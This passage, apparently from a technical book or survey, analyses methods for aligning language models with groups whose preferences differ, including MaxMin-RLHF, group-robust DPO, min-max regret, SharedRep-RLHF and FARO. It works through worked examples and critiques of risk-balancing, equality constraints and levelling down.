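Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the film-review data from the previous section. Ordinary RLHF had produced reviews that were too long for the minority, but MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test shows that the method can find a compromise where one exists, but it didn't cover cases where one group's gain is the other's loss.

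The second test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and the three pairs of simulated groups that disagreed about expertise, brevity and friendliness. GPT-4 played 40 annotators in each group, 30 for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth round of sorting, the algorithm had put every annotator in the right group. The table gives each group's win rates against the original model, again judged by GPT-4 on 50 prompts. In the rows with unequal ratios, group A is the majority and a single reward model learned from all annotators.

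| Training | Expertise: A | Expertise: B | Brevity: A | Brevity: B | Friendliness: A | Friendliness: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
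| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised group B's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 row. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting annotators only for two groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the worse-served group's win rate rose by 5.5 points for expertise, 0.8 for brevity and 2.9 for friendliness. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain all three gains.

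MaxMin-RLHF also left group A no worse off, even compared with the 10:1 row, which is surprising because the groups have opposite tastes. Perhaps training improved the answers in ways both groups liked. Whatever the reason, these results are little help in estimating how much a majority has to give up when the groups' preferences really conflict.

### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues build the same criterion into DPO, so a developer doesn't need any reward models. Their method, *group-robust DPO*, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

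$$\mathcal L_{\text{GR}}(\pi)=\max_{g}\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)=\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

$D_g$ contains the preference pairs from group $g$. The weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and add up to one, so the weighted sum of the groups' losses is largest when the worst-served group has all the weight. Writing the loss this way allows weight to shift gradually between groups during training.

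Each step draws one preference pair at random. If the pair comes from group $g$ and the policy's loss on it is $\ell$, the algorithm increases the group's weight,

$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. $N$ is the total number of pairs and $N_g$ is the number from the group, so the factor $N/N_g$ makes up for the fact that small groups come up less often. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to lower its loss on the pair, with a force proportional to the group's new weight and to the same factor.

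Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. The log of the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's then grows by 0.2 per step on average, so after ten steps the first group has about 88% of the weight. In real training, the first group's loss would fall as the policy improved for it, and its weight would grow more slowly.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error of this procedure shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, provided the loss is convex, which it is if training changes only the last layer of the language model. The same guarantee takes more steps when the smallest group is smaller, ten times as many if that group supplies 1% of the data instead of 10%.

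Group-robust DPO adds the group's name to each prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to produce one shared answer for groups that disagree. With group-robust DPO, a perfectly flexible policy could give every group its ideal answers at once, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that ordinary and worst-group reward maximisation have the same best policy in that case. The group weights matter because real models have limited data and capacity, so training has to correct some groups' errors before others'.

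In simulations with 300 comparisons from two groups, the researchers tested their group-robust training method against ordinary training and a simpler remedy, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80%, group-robust training did at most slightly better than reweighting. Its advantage was much clearer when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some versions of the simulation, however, a variant of the method lowered the worst-served group's loss but picked worse answers for that group than ordinary training did, because it had overfitted the data.

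The variant uses *identity preference optimization*, or IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses instead of widening the gap without limit. Ramesh and colleagues also used IPO in their five-country opinion experiment. Averaged over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary IPO. It also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. During training, the weights rose for the two countries that had started worst and fell for the other three.

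These gains are hard to measure precisely because the team kept 10% of the data for testing, which left between 31 and 71 pairs per country. An accuracy of 75% on 57 pairs, for instance, has a margin of error of about 11 points. The team also updated all the layers of the model, so the convergence proof doesn't cover this experiment.

Ramesh and colleagues themselves warn that the criterion "might be overly conservative" and lower average performance. They also say that it offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. For developers who want something in between, they propose the loss

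$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)+\chi\,\max_g\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

The developer fixes the weights $\mu_g$ in advance and chooses $\chi$ between 0 and 1. The objective is the worst-group loss when $\chi$ is 1 and an ordinary weighted average when it is 0. In the simulations, raising $\chi$ lowered the worst-served group's loss and raised the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$.

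### Which group has the lowest score?

MaxMin-RLHF compares one group's scores with another's, but preference data gives no basis for that comparison. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. The table shows three sets of scores for the 80–20 example, all of which fit the votes equally well. The last column assumes $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

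| Majority's scores for A and B | Minority's scores for A and B | Group with the lower average score | Worst-group policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and −1.1 | −1.1 and 1.1 | Depends on the policy | 50% |
| 2.2 and 0 | −2.2 and 0 | Always the minority | 10% |
| 0 and −2.2 | 0 and 2.2 | Always the majority | 90% |

The algorithm trains only for the minority in the second row and only for the majority in the third, although nobody's preferences have changed. The loss doesn't constrain a real reward model's zero point, which may depend on details such as the model's starting parameters.

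A developer could take each group's average score for the starting model's answers and subtract it from all of that group's scores. All three rows would then match the first. But this correction assumes that the starting model serves both groups equally well, and Ramesh and colleagues found that theirs did not.

In Sen's framework, which predates language models, the egalitarian rule requires comparing levels of utility between people, whereas maximising the total requires comparing only gains and losses. Votes between two answers don't provide either comparison. Group-robust DPO avoids the arbitrary zero point because its loss depends only on differences between scores, but it has trouble with groups whose own data are noisy, a problem discussed in the next section.

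*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) states a lemma that the lowest-scoring group is the one whose own ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the possible answers. This can't hold in general, because subtracting a large enough constant from all of one group's scores makes that group the lowest without changing its ideal policy. If the lemma did hold, MaxMin-RLHF would favour groups with mild or divided preferences, which are not obviously the ones most in need of protection.

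### Min-max regret

Chidambaram and colleagues proposed in 2024 to minimise the largest *regret* instead:

$$\pi_{\text{regret}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{u}\,\big[F_u(\pi_u)-F_u(\pi)\big]$$

A group's regret is the alignment gap from the previous section, measured for any policy $\pi$. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change its regret, because the constant appears in both terms and cancels. All three rows of the table therefore now lead to the same policy, which gives A half the time.

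The formula for the best RLHF policy turns regret into a distance:

$$F_u(\pi_u)-F_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_u\big]$$

Minimising the largest regret means finding the policy that stays as close as possible to the ideal policy of the group it fits worst. A developer can do this without building reward models by training one policy per group with DPO and then looking for a compromise between them.

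Comparing regret across groups still requires a one-point gap between scores to mean the same in every group. Suppose the majority chooses A 90% of the time, as before, but the minority now chooses B only 60% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the min-max regret policy gives A 69% of the time, which is closer to the majority's 90% than to the minority's 40%. That seems reasonable if the minority has only a mild preference, but less so if its members care a lot and some of them misread the answers, which would produce the same votes.

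Minimising the largest regret can also protect a different group than Sen's rule would. Suppose utilities were comparable, and one group got 2 points out of a possible 3 while another got 6 out of a possible 10. The first group would be worse off, but the second would have the larger regret, 4 points against 1. A developer who minimised the largest regret would therefore help the second group, even though its members already had three times as much utility.

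### Hidden groups and two-way comparisons

MaxMin-RLHF and min-max regret both need each group's preferences, but developers often have no group labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparisons between two answers can contain too little information to identify the groups.

To see why, suppose each annotator compares only one pair from three answers, A, B and C. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

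| | Half ABC, half CBA | Half ACB, half BCA |
|---|---|---|
| Result of every two-way comparison | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Share whose favourite is A | 50% | 50% |
| Share whose favourite is B | 0% | 50% |
| Share whose favourite is C | 50% | 0% |
| Answer that nobody ranks last | B | C |

Both populations give the same two-way results, which are also what random choices would give. But if people like their second choice nearly as much as their first, the worst-group criterion should pick B in the first population and C in the second. Asking each person to pick a favourite from all three answers would distinguish the populations. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore recommend *ternary* feedback, which involves three answers at a time, or other richer forms of feedback.

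Several comparisons from the same person also help. In the first population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, and the sorting step in MaxMin-RLHF relies on such links between a person's preferences. It sorted annotators perfectly when each followed one of two opposite rules, but real people differ in many ways at once, and some datasets contain only a few judgements from each person. Rankings provide extra information for little extra effort. Keeping rankings like those behind InstructGPT whole, with a record of who made them, preserves information that is lost when they are split into anonymous pairs.

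### Can a small group's preferences be learned?

A group's size doesn't affect its weight in the worst-group criterion, but it does affect how well the developer knows what the group wants. If MaxMin-RLHF fits the minority's reward model on very few comparisons, it will train the policy to satisfy an inaccurate estimate of the minority's preferences.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The answers suited the minority less well as its share fell, and the minority needed to supply roughly 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. This threshold comes from one small experiment. If a separate reward model is trained for each group, its error depends on the number of comparisons from that group, so a 1% minority in a very large dataset could have a better reward model than a 20% minority in a small one.

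The loss of accuracy can still be large for a given dataset. A 5% minority supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons, and the expected error with 500 is about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times as large as with all 10,000. A reward model trained only on the choices of PRISM's 31 Muslim participants would be unreliable.

Mukherjee and colleagues respond by learning from everyone what the groups have in common. Most groups want a correct answer to a maths problem, for example, even if they disagree about how long it should be. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, scores an answer with

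$$r_u(x,y)=\big\langle\phi(x,y),\;B\,w_u\big\rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise the prompt and answer. Each column of the matrix $B$ represents a trait, such as brevity, that people may care about. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The weights $w_u$ describe how much group $u$ cares about each trait, and they add up to one.

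GPT-2's summary has 768 numbers, so a separate linear reward model has to learn 768 weights from the minority's comparisons. With two shared traits, the model learns $B$ from the whole dataset, and only the way the minority weights the two traits has to be learned from its own comparisons. SharedRep-RLHF then trains the policy for the lowest-scoring group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. It also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that training doesn't push the policy toward high scores based on little evidence.

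The team's main theoretical result overstates the benefit. It bounds the error for every group by a quantity that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. But if a group supplied no comparisons, a developer could not learn how it weighs the traits, however much data the other groups provided. Sharing reduces what a developer has to learn from the minority, but the developer still needs some data from it.

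The experiments covered film reviews and maths problems for schoolchildren. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority wanted positive ones and cared somewhat about brevity. For the maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations with guiding questions. The experiments used formulas and trained classifiers in place of human annotators. The table shows how often the minority preferred the trained model's answers to those of a worst-group policy trained on the true scores. A figure of 50% would mean that estimating the scores made the answers no worse for the minority.

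| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% in win rate. That figure comes from a single experimental condition, maths with a 5% minority, where SharedRep-RLHF led by 20.4 percentage points. MaxMin-RLHF did much worse there than with a 1% minority. A shortage of data can't explain this, and an unlucky training run probably accounts for part of the gap. For film reviews, the lead ranged from 0.8 to 7.5 points.

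On the maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data, probably because the shared traits are shaped mainly by the majority's data and fit the minority imperfectly. Using the majority's data would then help while the minority has little of its own, but hurt once it has more. Both methods stayed far below 50% throughout, so even when the minority supplied a fifth of the data, it got much less than the worst-group criterion would have given it if its preferences were known perfectly.

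### When a tiny group steers the model

Even if a developer learns every group's preferences accurately, the worst-group criterion ignores how many people are served less well to protect the worst-served group. That sometimes seems right, as in the Pell Grant example, where it is hard to argue against helping low-income students on the grounds that few would benefit.

Minimising the largest regret seems less right when a small group has extreme preferences. Suppose 99% of people score A one point above B, and 1% score it ten points below. Without a KL penalty, the policy that minimises the largest regret gives A only one time in eleven. The 1% then has a regret of $10\times\frac{1}{11}$, equal to the 99%'s regret of $1\times\frac{10}{11}$.

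Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who scores B ten points above A chooses B in practically every comparison, while someone who scores A one point above B chooses A 73% of the time. A small group that votes as a bloc can therefore outweigh a large one whose members vary. The bloc might be people with a deep conviction, people who have agreed to vote together, or annotators who all misunderstood the same instruction, as some DICES annotators did. Expectation-maximization would find any of these blocs, because it groups people only by how similar their choices are.

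A defender of the criterion can reply that developers don't have to apply it in its pure form. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, which limits how far any group can pull it. Mixing in an average, as Ramesh and colleagues suggest, caps each group's weight. With $\chi=0.2$ and fixed weights that match the groups' shares, a 1% group gets at most $0.8\times1\%+20\%=20.8\%$ of the total weight. That is still about twenty times its share, but the group can no longer dictate the result.

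The developer can also decide which groups qualify for protection. In MaxMin-RLHF, this depends partly on the number of clusters, and neither the votes nor the algorithm can determine which number is fair. With two clusters, a 1% group will usually join whichever cluster's reward model better predicts its choices, where the other members will outvote it. With ten, it may get its own cluster and the same protection as a group fifty times its size.

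## Should a model's error be equal across groups?

Under *risk balancing*, a model is fair when its average loss is the same for every group, whereas the worst-group criterion depends only on the loss of the group with the highest loss. Risk balancing comes from research on classifiers, which sort people such as loan applicants or patients into categories. Since 2025, researchers have applied versions of it to reward models.

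### The average plus a penalty for spread

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness Risk Measures*, begin with the group risk, which is a model's average loss on the examples from one group:

$$R_s(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid S=s\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ its input, $Y$ the correct label, $\ell$ the loss and $S$ the group. They call a model perfectly fair if $R_s$ is the same for every group. Nobody can guarantee this on new examples after training on limited data, so they minimise

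$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_S(f)\big]+\lambda\,D\big(R_S(f)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary average loss, since it weights each group by its share of the data. $D$ measures how much the risks differ across groups, for instance by their standard deviation, and the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose two equally large groups compare answers A and B. One group chooses A 90% of the time and the other 70%, and a single reward model has to predict both groups' choices with one probability $q$. The standard deviation of two equally weighted risks is half the difference between them. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 3, the best prediction is then

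$$q=0.8-0.1\lambda$$

With no penalty, the model predicts A 80% of the time, the pooled average. With $\lambda=1$ it predicts 70%, which is exactly right for the group that is harder to predict. This is also the worst-group solution, because the average of two numbers plus half their difference equals the larger number.

Williamson and Menon make the connection to the worst-group criterion more general with *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. An investor uses it to ask how large the average loss would be in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Applied to groups, it is

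$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[R_S\mid R_S>q_\alpha(R_S)\big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the level of risk that a share $\alpha$ of the population does not exceed. If four equally large groups have losses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives the average of the two highest, 0.8. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the measure becomes the ordinary average, 0.6. As it approaches 1, only the worst-served group counts, and the measure is 0.9.

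When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, a group's size still matters. The group with the highest loss gets a weight equal to its share of the data divided by $1-\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100%. With $\alpha=0.9$, a group that supplies 1% of the data can have at most 10% of the weight, which is ten times its share of the data. A developer can use $\alpha$ to limit how far a tiny group steers the model while still giving it more influence than its size alone would.

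Williamson and Menon tried nine values of $\alpha$ on an artificial dataset and on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records, with gender as the group. As $\alpha$ rose, the difference between the two groups' risks shrank and their average risk grew. The experiments used simple classifiers and only two groups, so they show the direction of the trade-off but give little evidence of its size in a language model.

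### Equal rewards in alignment

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measures equality across groups with a *fairness index*. The index is 1 when every group gives an answer the same reward, and 0 when the rewards are as unequal as possible. The experiments use *federated* training, in which groups' data stay separate. Before preference training, the index was already between 0.83 and 0.98. Giving extra weight to groups with low rewards often raised it to 0.99.

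*APPA* (2026) uses the same index to control how training weights the groups. While the index is below 0.99, groups with lower rewards get more weight, and once it reaches 0.99, training returns to a plain average. The index alone can't show whether this helped those groups, because it would also be 1 if every group got equally bad answers. In both studies, the groups are in the position of annotators, because the model learns to predict their preferences.

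### Three fairness constraints on a reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, or FARO, add equality constraints to the training of a reward model. Each preference pair carries a sensitive attribute $S$, such as gender, which should not affect how well the model predicts people's choices. It also carries an unrestricted attribute $U$, such as age, which may. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. A developer enforces one of three constraints:

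- *Demographic parity*: the average of $p$ is nearly the same in all groups, so $\big\lvert\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=j]\big\rvert\le\gamma$ for any groups $i$ and $j$.
- *Equalized odds*: the averages are nearly the same among pairs that the model ranks correctly ($Y=1$), and also among those it ranks wrongly ($Y=0$), so $\big\lvert\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i,Y=y]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=j,Y=y]\big\rvert\le\kappa$.
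- *Counterfactual fairness*: the averages are nearly the same among people who share the unrestricted attribute, so $\big\lvert\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i,U=k]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=j,U=k]\big\rvert\le\mu$.

The names of these criteria come from research on classifiers, but their meanings have changed. A bank satisfies demographic parity if it approves loans for the same share of men and women, whether or not they would repay. In FARO, a positive result means that the model agrees with the annotator, so demographic parity amounts to risk balancing with $1-p$ as the loss.

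Equalized odds normally compares people with the same true outcome, such as all borrowers who would repay. FARO instead compares pairs on which the model was right, which is a much weaker requirement. A reward model could rank 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 60% of another's and still satisfy FARO's equalized odds, if it gave the annotator's choice a probability of 80% whenever it was right and 30% whenever it was wrong. Demographic parity would reveal the difference, because the average probability of the annotator's choice would be 75% for the first group and 60% for the second.

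Counterfactual fairness usually means that a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. FARO's version instead compares actual groups, so with age as the unrestricted attribute, it compares young men with young women and older men with older women.

### The training game

To enforce a constraint, FARO solves

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathcal{L}(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

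where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual reward-model loss and $C$ lists how far each comparison between groups exceeds the tolerance. This time $\lambda$ is a list of penalties, one per comparison, and the algorithm sets them itself. They start at zero, so the algorithm first trains an ordinary reward model. It then measures the violations, raises the corresponding penalties and trains again from a random starting point. After a fixed number of rounds, it averages the parameters of all the models.

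To save computation, the algorithm compares each group with one reference group rather than comparing every pair. Nine groups, such as three genders combined with three kinds of employment, form 36 pairs but need only eight comparisons. However, two groups that are each within the tolerance of the reference can differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance.

Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks as the number of rounds and the size of the smallest group grow. The part due to limited data is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, so it is ten times as large when the smallest group has 100 comparisons as when it has 10,000. The proof assumes convexity, which neural networks don't have. Averaging the parameters of networks trained from different random starting points often produces a network much worse than any of them.

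### What the FARO experiments measured

In the most direct test, models used US census data to predict whether people had jobs. Each fairness constraint reduced the gap it targeted. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007, the equalized odds gap from 0.112 to 0.073, and the counterfactual fairness gap from 0.062 to 0.042. Accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to between 88.4% and 88.9%. The equalized odds result is uncertain because the original gap had a standard deviation of 0.132.

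Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score measures how far the model's other answers follow stereotypes, and a score of 0 means they show no such tendency.

| Model | Before reward training | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
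|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on the same questions changed by less than two points for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi. But the table's baseline is the original language model, with no ordinary reward model trained on PRISM for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in bias came from the fairness constraint and how much from PRISM's preferences. Equalized odds reduced bias least in all three models, which would make sense if it is the weakest constraint, but Choi and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

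The groups also changed between training and testing. PRISM records the demographics of annotators, while BBQ concerns the people described in its questions. A reward model can predict men's and women's choices equally well and still prefer answers that stereotype disabled people, especially if male and female annotators share those stereotypes. So the BBQ results are evidence about how answers portray people, but they don't show that any group of annotators got a model that suited it better.

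In another test, a language model wrote ten responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Choi and colleagues divided the toxicity of the chosen responses by that of responses taken directly from the language model. FARO lowered this ratio from 0.71 to between 0.19 and 0.46 for Gemma, but only by 0.01 to 0.08 for the other two models.

### Does a fair reward model give a fair policy?

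In both of these tests, the reward model chose among ready-made answers. To extend the result to RLHF, Choi and colleagues state a theorem that a policy trained with a FARO reward model is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. Their proof begins with the fact that larger gaps between rewards produce larger gaps between the policy's probabilities, and from this they conclude that a less unfair reward model must produce a less unfair policy.

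That step is invalid in general, because averages can hide differences that training magnifies. The table shows two reward models, each with two groups. The percentages under "Reward model" are the probabilities each model assigns to annotators' choices. The policy figures assume $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives each answer in a pair half the time.

| | Reward model, group 1 | Reward model, group 2 | Policy gives group 1's choice | Policy gives group 2's choice |
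|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | 60% on every pair | 90% on half the pairs, 30% on the rest | 98% | 50% |
| Unequal averages | 60% on every pair | 90% on every pair | 98% | over 99.9% |

The reward model in the top row satisfies demographic parity, since both groups average 60%, yet it leads to a policy that serves them very differently. The one in the bottom row has a 30-point gap but leads to a policy that serves them almost equally. Fair rewards may still help in practice, but a developer would have to test the policy for fairness too.

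Choi and colleagues also prove that training can add at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ to the starting model's unfairness, where KL is the trained policy's distance from the starting model. This limit reaches 1, the largest unfairness possible, when KL reaches 0.5.

### Equal scores for different groups' questions

People from different groups often ask different questions, so a fairness test that changes only a name or a pronoun in a prompt can miss how a model treats their usual requests. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, therefore define fairness as an equal average reward on each group's own prompts, provided that the answers are equally good:

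$$\Big\lvert\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_G}[M(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_{G'}}[M(x)]\Big\rvert\le\epsilon$$

$M$ is the reward model's score and $X_G$ is the set of prompts from group $G$. The eight occupational groups are academic fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. Each prompt asks for the abstract of a paper with a given title, and the answer is the paper's original abstract. Song and colleagues collected 2,000 title–abstract pairs per field and scored them with eight leading reward models.

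All eight models gave significantly different average scores to different fields. In each model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. The pattern was similar across most models. The field averages from Nemotron, a 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, had a correlation above 0.8 with those from five other models and a negative correlation with those from the remaining two.

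These differences may not affect anyone, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, as it was in MaxMin-RLHF, and can differ between prompts. They would matter if a developer used a single cutoff for all prompts, for example to filter training data, because good answers in low-scoring fields would then miss the cutoff more often.

The arbitrary zero point also undermines another finding. Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two that ranked highest on a standard leaderboard, Nemotron and ArmoRM, had the smallest differences between fields, 12% and 10%. Each percentage is the largest difference between fields divided by the model's average score, so adding a constant to all the scores changes it. One model's figure was −112% because its average was negative. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation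 within them, doesn't depend on the zero point. By that measure, ArmoRM was still the most equal of the eight models, but Nemotron was the second most unequal.

The benchmark represents users by the questions they might ask, but nobody from any field judged an answer. It also treats abstracts from all fields as equally good because experts wrote them. A reward model that favours long answers, for example, would give lower scores to a field with short abstracts.

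### Levelling down

Equality has a defect that doesn't depend on how one measures it: a developer can achieve it by making the better-served group worse off. In the example with groups that choose A 90% and 70% of the time, this begins once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. The objective for a prediction above 50% is

$$\frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,R_{70}+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,R_{90}$$

so the weight on the 90% group's loss becomes negative, and increasing that loss improves the result. With $\lambda=1$, the losses are 0.44 for the 90% group and 0.61 for the 70% group. With $\lambda=2$, they are 0.55 and 0.63. Both groups are worse off, but the gap between them is smaller. With $\lambda=3$, the model predicts 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and has a loss of 0.69 for everyone.

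Williamson and Menon rule this out by requiring that a model with lower risk for every group always gets a better result. Conditional value at risk meets this requirement, but the average plus a large multiple of the standard deviation does not.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that groups are commonly made equal by making the better-off group worse off, which they call *levelling down*. In their example, a cancer-screening system misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can catch more of the Black patients' cancers by reclassifying uncertain cases as high-risk, until there are too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, which leaves more of their cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

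An equality rule doesn't specify the level at which groups should be equal, so a system that detects every cancer and one that detects none both satisfy it. Developers therefore usually choose the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions. As a result, the most accurate model that satisfies the rule tends to improve one group's results and worsen the other's, even though no one intended harm.

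Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Papers often report only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell whether it closed because the worse-off group did better or because the better-off group did worse.

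The objection is older than machine learning. Philosophers use it against *strict egalitarianism*, the view that equality is the only thing that matters in distributing a good. If a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard, strict egalitarianism implies that it would be better for all three to drown than for one to. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by also valuing welfare.

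Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. The hospital would require the system to detect at least, say, 85% of cancers in each group, and would have no reason to lower the rate for a group already at 95%. A developer of a reward model could set a minimum accuracy for each group of annotators. The developer would have to justify the number, whereas requiring equality seems to involve no such choice.

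However, lowering the better-off group's results can help the worse-off group when the people a model writes about are competing with each other. If a chatbot writes warmer reference letters for men than for women, toning down the men's letters can improve a woman's chance of getting the job. By contrast, a user seems to gain nothing when somebody else's chatbot gives worse recipes. The case for equality between groups is therefore stronger when a model's answers help to rank people than when they only serve the person who asked.

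### Groups that disagree among themselves

Equal loss would be a poor target even for a model that made no avoidable mistakes. Suppose the reward model knows which group an annotator belongs to and predicts each group's choices as well as possible, at 90% and 70%. Its losses are

$$-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1\approx0.33\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.7\ln0.7-0.3\ln0.3\approx0.61$$

The difference remains because choices in the 70% group are inherently harder to predict. To equalise the losses, a developer would have to make the model worse for the consistent group, for example by having it give A a probability of 55.5% instead of 90%. A minimum standard has the same problem if it sets a maximum loss of 0.5, because no model could get the less consistent group's loss that low.

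Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, recommend subtracting the unavoidable part. A group's *excess loss*, which they call regret, is

$$E_s(f)=R_s(f)-\min_{f'}R_s(f')$$

where the minimum is the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group. It is the counterpart, for errors of prediction, of the policy regret in the previous section. For the model that predicts 90% and 70%, both groups' excess losses are zero, so equality no longer requires any harm.

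The worst-group criterion needs the same correction. The table is again for a single reward model that doesn't know who is judging and has to make one prediction for both groups.

| Aim | Prediction for A | Loss, 90% group | Loss, 70% group | Excess loss, 90% group | Excess loss, 70% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 70% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0 |
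| Lowest worst-group excess loss | 81% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Minimising the highest loss gives the inconsistent group a perfect prediction and ignores the other group, while minimising the highest excess loss divides the error evenly between the two groups.

Group-robust DPO can fail in this way because it increases a group's weight according to its raw loss. With losses fixed at 0.61 and 0.33, the inconsistent group would gradually take nearly all the weight, although the model has nothing left to learn about it. The model would then correct any remaining errors for the other group very slowly. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the same danger for worst-group training in general, where one very noisy group can dominate the maximum and training nearly ignores the others.

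A numerical example from Agarwal and Zhang shows how bad the resulting choice can be. One source always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to estimate each source's average using the same number, either 0.3 or 0.6. The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. But the random source has an expected squared error of at least 0.25 whatever the estimate. The highest loss is therefore 0.29 for an estimate of 0.3 and 0.26 for an estimate of 0.6, so worst-case training picks 0.6. Excess loss subtracts the lowest loss that either estimate achieves on each source. The highest excess loss is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimizing it picks 0.3.

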